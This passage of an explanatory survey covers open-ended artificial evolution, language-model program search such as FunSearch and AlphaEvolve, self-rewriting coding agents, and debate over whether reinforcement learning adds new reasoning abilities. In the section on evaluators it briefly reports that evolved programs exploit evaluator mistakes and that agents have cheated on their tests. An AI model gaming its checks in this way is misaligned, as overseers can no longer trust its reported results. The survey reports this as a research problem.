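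*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known success, though this OpenAI study used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored by staying out of sight and seekers by seeing them. Neither team scored for using objects. The seekers first learned to chase. The hiders then built shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. The seekers discovered they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes in place.

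Each new strategy created a problem for the other team to solve. Baker and colleagues also found that agents learned skills more relevant to people by competing than by being rewarded for exploring. But the researchers counted only six phases, and their world contained little besides walls, boxes and ramps.

### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune (2019), one of POET's creators, proposes in *AI-GAs* to apply this approach to all of AI research. He contrasts the usual "manual" approach, in which people invent and assemble the parts of an intelligent system, with an AI-generating algorithm that would discover how to build one. The algorithm would need to find the structure of the neural networks, find the algorithms by which they learn, and generate environments for them to learn in. POET is an early attempt at generating environments. Clune's main evidence that this can work is that Darwinian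 evolution, a simple process, produced human intelligence.

Evolution did so using a whole planet over billions of years, so the obvious objection is the amount of computation needed. A single POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores to produce networks with roughly 2,800 adjustable weights each, and these networks only had to control walking in two dimensions. Designers can save a lot of computation by starting with neural networks and gradient training instead of waiting for evolution to invent learning, but nobody knows how much of the original process they can skip. Clune claims only that either approach could succeed first and that both are worth pursuing.

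The safety objection is harder to answer with more hardware. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People run open-ended searches to find things they can't predict, so restricting a search to predictable results would defeat its purpose. The organisms in Ray's Tierra could run only on a simulated computer, so they could not spread as viruses. This simple containment works for organisms that people only want to observe, but a generated AI would be of little use unless people acted on what it produced.

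### Is any artificial system open-ended?

No finite run can show that a system will never stall, so researchers have looked for signs that it is still producing novelty. The best-established measures, called evolutionary activity statistics, track how long components such as particular genes persist in a population. An open-ended system should keep producing new components that last. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that such measurements in Tierra and several similar systems showed adaptive success growing for a while and then levelling off.

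Passing such a test would not be conclusive, though. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they specified in advance, so they may miss a new kind. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that the activity measures do not distinguish novelty that builds on earlier novelty from novelty that doesn't.

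*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) tries to define open-endedness more precisely. It requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer must keep being surprised, but also get better at predicting the products by studying earlier ones. This excludes random noise, which is always surprising but doesn't become easier to predict with study. Under this definition, a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another.

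*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which novelty counts only if it forces a change in the model of the system, and sometimes in the concepts used to build it. By that standard, a taller stump in the original POET would be only variation. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says the field still has no rigorous definition and proposes one based on whether an agent can keep acquiring useful information about its environment.

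Experimental results have not changed much either. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity. *Enhanced POET* claims "a definitive demonstration of open-endedness", but an experiment of this kind can show at most that novelty continued until the researchers ended the run. *Genesis* (2026) introduces a platform for removing the fitness function completely and testing which parts of a system keep evolution going without one. This is a sensible way to study the problem, and the need for it suggests that researchers have settled little since Tierra.

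Language models give artificial evolution a much richer starting point. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained on vast amounts of human text supplied the missing ingredients for open-ended AI, but conceded that it "remains elusive". In *TerraLingua* (2026), a population of language-model agents shares a world, with no preset goals, and chooses its own activities. Language models make it easier to generate varied behaviour but harder to tell what is new, because an agent that appears to invent a custom or a tool may be repeating something from its training text.

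## Evolving programs with language models

A language model makes much better changes to a long program than random mutation does. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, including a great deal of source code. Given a program, its score and some error messages, it can return an edited version that usually runs. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays much the same.

A language model gives the search a much larger designed starting point than Samuel's checkers features or Ray's Tierra ancestor did. It supplies standard algorithms, software libraries and tricks that programmers have written about for decades. When such a system produces a good program, it can be hard to tell how much came from the search and how much was already in the model.

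### FunSearch

FunSearch, an early Google DeepMind system of this kind, made progress on the cap set problem, an open problem in mathematics. The problem involves a grid of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Nobody knows the largest size beyond six dimensions, and in eight there are far too many collections to check.

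In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that builds a cap set by repeatedly adding the allowed point with the highest priority. FunSearch evolved only the function that calculates the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same value. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, followed by the first line of a v2 for the model to complete. FunSearch stored the programs in several separate populations, called islands. It periodically emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

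After about a million model outputs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The result was a short program instead of a list of points, so people could learn from it. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated the coordinates symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to improve on the function's result.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

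AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can edit a whole file of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of model outputs, where FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and gives them much more information.

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

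1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with several other programs for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit, written as passages of code to find and the text to put in their place. A fast Gemini model provides many proposals, and a slower, stronger one provides occasional better ones.
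4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program through the evaluator. It can start with small, easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, which combines islands with an archive of niches like those in quality-diversity methods.

In one example from the paper, the parent program trains an image classifier. The model increased the network's residual blocks from three to six and added a penalty on large weights. Its output included an explanation that the first change would let the network learn more complex features and the second would help it generalise. Random mutation would almost never make two such changes together, let alone make both correctly.

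Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed, on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results got significantly worse when the model started from the original program every time instead of building on earlier programs. Removing the background information also made results worse, as did using only a small model on matrix multiplication. So both the accumulated programs and the model's knowledge contributed to AlphaEvolve's results.

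### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a 1969 method by the mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49. AlphaEvolve improved a standard numerical search program through 15 mutations, and the improved program found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to large matrices divided into blocks. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, applying it at six successive levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

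Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size; the previous record was 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems and advised on how to state them.

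AlphaEvolve's engineering results are easier to value. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a short formula based on how much of each machine's free processor time and memory a job would use. Measurements after Google adopted the rule showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule had been in use for more than a year by the time of the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, also made a routine in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. A third result, a simpler design for a chip circuit, is less impressive because other design software found the same improvement independently.

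Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its chips and offers it to other companies. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports 30% fewer errors in one kind of DNA analysis. It also reports that a network for planning electricity grids now finds workable solutions more than 88% of the time, up from 14%. These examples show what AlphaEvolve can do, but the company chose them and doesn't say how many projects failed, so we can't tell how often it succeeds.

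### Evolving the agent itself

A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and controls what it does next. Because the scaffold is code, an agent that edits code can also edit its own scaffold.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal version, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will lead to better results. But useful changes to real software rarely come with such a proof. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new prompt will help a language model fix more bugs.

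The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), whose creators include Jeff Clune, replaces the proof with a test. It picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a good score, and has that agent change its own scaffold. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. In the original experiments, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

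The researchers also tested two simpler versions. One used the original agent to make all the changes, so an agent's gains in coding did not make it better at improving agents. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. Both performed much worse than the full system. The second result is consistent with Avida, where one lineage that evolved the hardest function included an organism worse than its parent.

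Two successors changed different parts of this design. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants have done, because an agent with a good score can have poor descendants. Hyperagents puts the agent and the procedure that modifies it into one program, so the system can also rewrite that procedure.

| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program and, optionally, some of the instructions in its prompts | The evaluator, the search procedure and the language models |
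| Gödel machine | Any of its own code | In principle nothing, but every rewrite needs a proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and control code | The language model, the test tasks and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | The same | The same, but with a parent rule based on descendants |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making changes | The language model and the test tasks |

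Apart from the Gödel machine, which exists only as a design, these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. They improve how well the software uses a model people have already trained.

Rewriting the improvement procedure seems to help somewhat. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that revises both its skills and, more slowly, the procedure by which it revises them. When its developers froze the procedure, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 48.9% on one question-answering test, from 45.3% to 37.2% on another, and from 94.2% to 92.3% on a set of simulated household tasks. The gains from revising the procedure are modest, and they give little sign that improvement compounds.

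### How much does the evolving add?

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers mostly test two open systems of the same kind, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer model outputs. For example, it rejects proposals that are too similar to programs it already has.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts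 mean little, but its added complexity gave no clear advantage. AlphaEvolve did much better on the 11-dimensional sphere problem, with 593 spheres against 438 for the simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve, but it probably had a far larger budget and more expert advice.

How people stated a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison reached the same value. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes such advice, but in only one of three runs without it.

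A few sentences of human advice in the prompt can change the outcome, even when they express only a general attitude. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improve programs for six tasks while following different short statements of values. One statement favoured bold changes over safe adjustments, and another favoured the opposite. On a programming-contest problem, all ten runs with the bold statement beat all ten with its opposite. Across the six tasks, the bold statement did better than no statement, and letting the agent revise its own values narrowed the differences.

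Comparisons like these are difficult because a count of programs can miss some of what a complicated search uses its budget on. Xu, Han and colleagues solved this in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) by counting all the tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars, on 40 problems from a programming contest with no known perfect answers. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and saw five public test cases, but were scored on hidden ones. The researchers recorded their predictions before running the experiment.

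| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by the researchers | 27 | 1,402 |
| Best of many independent programs | 96 | 1,426 |
| AIDE, which extends a tree of programs from the best one | 47 | 1,429 |
| Refining one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve, short refinements that usually start from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Short refinements that each start afresh | 54 | 1,560 |

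The gap of 18 points between the two best methods could easily be chance, but both were clearly ahead of ShinkaEvolve and of independent sampling. ShinkaEvolve scored lower partly because archived programs filled nearly half of each prompt, so each new program used more tokens. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve when it had twice as many tokens and tested 47 programs per problem. In a separate batch, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below the two best methods.

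These results agree with the AlphaEvolve tests better than they seem to. Novikov and colleagues compared evolution with starting from the same program every time, and Xu and colleagues also found that revising programs beats never revising them. Refinement is itself a small evolutionary process, since it varies a program and keeps the best version so far. The study is evidence against keeping a large archive when the search budget is small. However, the researchers used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and a much longer search might make better use of an archive. Refinement also clearly beat independent sampling only on this benchmark.

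Evolving the agent may be more useful, because one improved agent can work on many later problems. Xu and colleagues cite AIDE², in which a stronger model rewrote an agent over 85 rounds. On ten contest problems, with a budget of $5 each, the agent's score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, while fresh refinements with the same model scored 1,566. The budget excluded the rewriting, which took about eight days, so whether the rewriting was worthwhile depends on how often people use the agent afterwards.

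Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* to find where the improvements came from. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The best program at the end of a 100-step run was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most edits were on branches that did not lead to it. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

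The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numbers in them. With only 24 evaluations each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the final result of the run they came from. Ordinary tuning could therefore have achieved most of what evolution did late in those runs. The valuable steps were the earlier ones that gave a program its structure, and a language model often produces those from what it learned in training.

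### Learning more from each trial

Most of these systems give the model little information about a program beyond its score. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) assign each island to an agent that remembers the whole search and can write and run its own experiments before submitting a program. They compared it with the same system without experiments, and with OpenEvolve, using three inexpensive language models and five runs of each.

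One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The score was the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The average excess was 3.4% to 4.5% with experiments, depending on the model, and 5.5% to 6.3% without them, about the same as OpenEvolve's. On a standard set of unseen problems, the new rules also beat the one FunSearch had found, with an excess of 2.9% to 4.1% against 5.3%. The experiments made a run several times as expensive, but the average cost per run was at most about $4.50.

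One run shows why experiments help. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the usual rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for even the smallest item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste based on the room it had left, built a rule from these estimates and tuned it on its own sequences. Its first submission reduced the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%.

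The experiments also helped the system recover equations from data. It recovered the structure of 11 out of 12 equations with experiments and 6 without them, while a conventional genetic programming system recovered 1. Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per equation, so this is weaker evidence than the bin-packing result.

Another way to learn more is to compare everything the population has tried. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run of an earlier method, Group-Evolving Agents, the population as a whole solved 9 more of 60 programming tasks than its best single agent. In the paper's own method, a language model reads the records of all the agents that attempted a task and looks for differences between those that succeeded and those that failed. On one task, 10 of 17 attempts ended with no code submitted because an agent could finish without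 checking that it had produced anything. The comparison revealed this, and the next version added the check.

With the same models, starting agent and number of generations, this method solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of 225 Polyglot tasks, 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points more than Group-Evolving Agents. It also used 36% and 59% fewer tokens. Each method was run only two or three times, but this method's worst run beat Group-Evolving Agents' best run on both benchmarks. An archive can therefore be worth keeping if the system extracts lessons from it instead of copying old programs into every prompt.

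Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, went furthest by removing the test tasks from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). Their system, ELITE, proposes several improvements to an agent and writes each as a separate version. A language model then reads the versions, decides which changes are useful and compatible, and combines them into the next agent. The only automatic checks are that the code runs and its basic functions work.

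On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley–Gödel Machine 88.3%, leads of fewer than two tasks, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE. These results suggest that much of the progress in such systems comes from the model's judgement of what good agent code looks like, and less from selection by score.

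Evaluation is still necessary. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed. They also needed test tasks afterwards to find out that the agent had improved. The model's judgement is based on what people have written about building software, so the method should work best where that knowledge is good. The method gives no way to notice when a sensible-looking change makes the agent worse.

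### Cheap and faithful scores

All the successes above depended on an evaluator that could score many candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues therefore left out tasks that require experiments by hand, such as laboratory work. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, but a search with 1,000 such candidates would take 100,000 hours of computing. An agent that runs its own experiments can reduce the number of official tests. In five of six comparisons, the agents built by Peng and colleagues needed 20 or fewer official tests to match the quality OpenEvolve reached in 180 iterations.

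Noisy scores can make a search pick a program that scored well by luck over a better one. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for better ways of organising a model's calls on competition mathematics, which scored each candidate on only three passes through the questions. Every design the searches picked did worse on new questions than taking the most common of several answers.

Programs can also fit the public tests too closely. Pelleriti and colleagues found this overfitting on at least 30% of their contest problems for two of the four systems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

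Some programs exploit mistakes in the evaluator, and evolved agents have cheated on their tests. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand. This work can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that a valid solution had to satisfy.

Google's scheduling rule avoided most of these problems. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed real workloads, and the engineers tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. The rule could only rank machines that the existing software had identified as suitable, so a bad rule might have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it.

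## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, whereas an evolutionary search can improve the programs the model writes, or the software around it, without changing them. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting models do far better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think this is because the training teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before, while others think it makes them more consistent at problems they could already solve occasionally.

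### Learning from checked answers

The method's full name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The evaluator is a simple rule that compares the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics, or runs the model's code on a set of tests in programming. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but not worked solutions.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), handles each problem in four steps:

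1. The model writes several solutions. It picks each token by chance, using the probabilities it assigns, so the solutions differ.
2. The evaluator gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to get an "advantage", A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

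Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

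The algorithm scores whole solutions, so it has the same trouble as Friedberg's Learner in dividing credit among steps. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely too. This partly averages out over many solutions, because harmful steps appear more often in failed ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The founding case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it with GRPO and no worked solutions. Its base model had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags.

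On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both of the higher scores are well above the average human contestant's.

The model's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. It increasingly checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the beginning.

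Nobody had shown the model how to do this during the RL stage, but its prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They concluded that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that RL could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

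DeepSeek-R1-Zero also received little feedback during training. It wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and a right-or-wrong mark conveys at most one bit, so the whole run provided less than a megabyte of information about which answers were correct. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had no search to learn from, so the mathematics it used must have come mostly from pretraining. RL may still have combined this knowledge in ways the base model could not.

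### What pass@k measures

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success on one attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
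| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 63% |

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. With 256 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time nearly always counts as solvable, while one that it solves 0.01% of the time nearly always counts as unsolvable. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could solve any problem that has a written solution.

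The claim that RL added nothing new is interesting only if the base model can succeed in a number of attempts that people could actually run. For example, an untrained AlphaGo Zero plays at random, so it has some chance of playing exactly as a champion would. But with about 200 options per move, it would need around 10²³⁰ games to match 100 of the champion's moves, and nobody would say that it could already play Go.

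A model's pass@k on a test is the average over the problems, so its pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, pass@1 rises to 63% and pass@256 falls to 70%.

The same formula shows when RL can learn from a problem. With p = 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 solutions contain a success. With p = 0.0001, only one group in 625 does, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training problems less than twice on average. Such a problem can become useful only if the model first learns something from easier problems that raises its chance of solving the hard one.

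*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this by training Alibaba's small Qwen models on problems of different difficulty. The 2026 study found that the models learned most from problems they solved in some but not all of eight attempts. Leaving out the hardest problems worked better than training on the full set. A lucky success on a very hard problem could even be harmful. On one geometry problem, a model wrote only the number 40, which happened to be right, and the algorithm rewarded it for skipping the reasoning.

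### The case that RL only selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set off the dispute by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, before and after RL. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL models were better on a single attempt, by nearly 30 percentage points in one case. But as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did.

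In one reinforcement learning (RL) run, the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. The base model also assigned quite high probabilities to the RL model's solutions, similar to those of its own more typical solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

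Guessing could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the RL model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the RL model for 4 of 6. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

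By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve, including at large k. A small model can therefore acquire new ways of solving problems, but in these experiments it did so only by learning from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more RL would change the result.

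The results of Yue and colleagues also understate what RL achieves in practice. Someone who asks a model a question once benefits from a higher pass@1. A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who has a way to check which of the 256 answers is right. If an ability is something a system does reliably, then a base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts lacks it, and RL that raises the rate to 90% has added it. Their results then challenge only the idea that RL discovered the solutions.

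### Solutions the base model doesn't find

The main reply in 2025 was that the RL runs had been too short. NVIDIA used its Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) method to train a model for many more steps, and the model reportedly solved problems that the base model had missed even with extensive sampling. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to fall.

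It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's solution is new, because nobody can check everything the model has read. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace strings of letters with single letters, for example "dff" with "b". During pretraining, the model saw only chains of single replacements, run in both directions. In the RL stage, it had to shrink a long string to one letter using at most 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for a properly formatted solution that ended in the right letter. On the harder problems, making one replacement at a time took too many tokens.

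Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although its RL training had included only the three easier groups. It had learned to merge steps, so that if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in one step. These merged steps became more common than single replacements after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused them from problem to problem.

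Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the successful solutions. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that appeared in some of those solutions. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged shortcuts that were more common in the failures.

A test on a real language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result. After RL, the model found short ways of simplifying logic circuits within 16 attempts, though it had rarely found them in 1,024 attempts before RL. These methods also worked with other variables.

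The experiment shows that RL can combine steps a model already knows into a new procedure when easier problems lead up to it. The small model's shorter procedure is new in the way that long multiplication is new to a child who can only add, even if the model would probably have solved the hard problems with a higher token limit.

RL seems much less able to give a model a way of reasoning it lacks. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that first learned from worked solutions to short arithmetic problems of two types, one suited to reasoning forwards and the other to reasoning backwards. One model saw only forward solutions, another saw only backward ones, and a third saw both but chose between them at random. RL then improved the first two on longer problems until they stalled at about 60% and 50%, with almost no progress on the type of problem that didn't suit their one strategy.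 The third model learned when to use each strategy and did much better.

A few examples from a stronger model can fill such a gap. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could do. They chose 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it, and trained the model on a stronger model's solutions. They then ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole procedure three times.

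On three mathematics tests, the models' average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the two methods differed in both the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, the comparison can't separate their effects. The result for ordinary RL supports Yue and colleagues, and the larger gain suggests that a small amount of outside help can raise pass@256 substantially.

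### How little has to change

A second group of studies tested how much of RL's improvement the base model could achieve without further training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) changed only the first two tokens of each answer. When they made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The RL version of the model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. RL had also made these openings far more common, which suggests that much of what it taught the models was how to begin their answers.

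The word "okay" works because of the model's training data. It opens 83% of the model-written reasoning examples in the data from a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Its accuracy with the opening "Chicken" was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% when they left the data unchanged. On one problem, the model trained on the unchanged data followed that opening with a made-up question about chicken nuggets.

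On harder problems, the opening seems to matter less. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, where RL raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's solutions with "Alright" raised accuracy to only 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain.

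Those few tokens had a large effect because the base model continued from each of them. Its solutions became nearly twice as long, at about 6,200 tokens, so 4% still means around 250 borrowed tokens in a typical solution. When the base model used its own most likely token at the same kind of point, it scored only 14.7%. Sampling in a way that favours text the base model already rates as probable gave no consistent gain on the AIME either. RL had therefore taught the model to make some choices it would not usually have made, even if it had always given them some probability.

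The mixture of the two models also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the RL model (67.5% versus 61.4%). This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that RL reduces the variety of a model's solutions.

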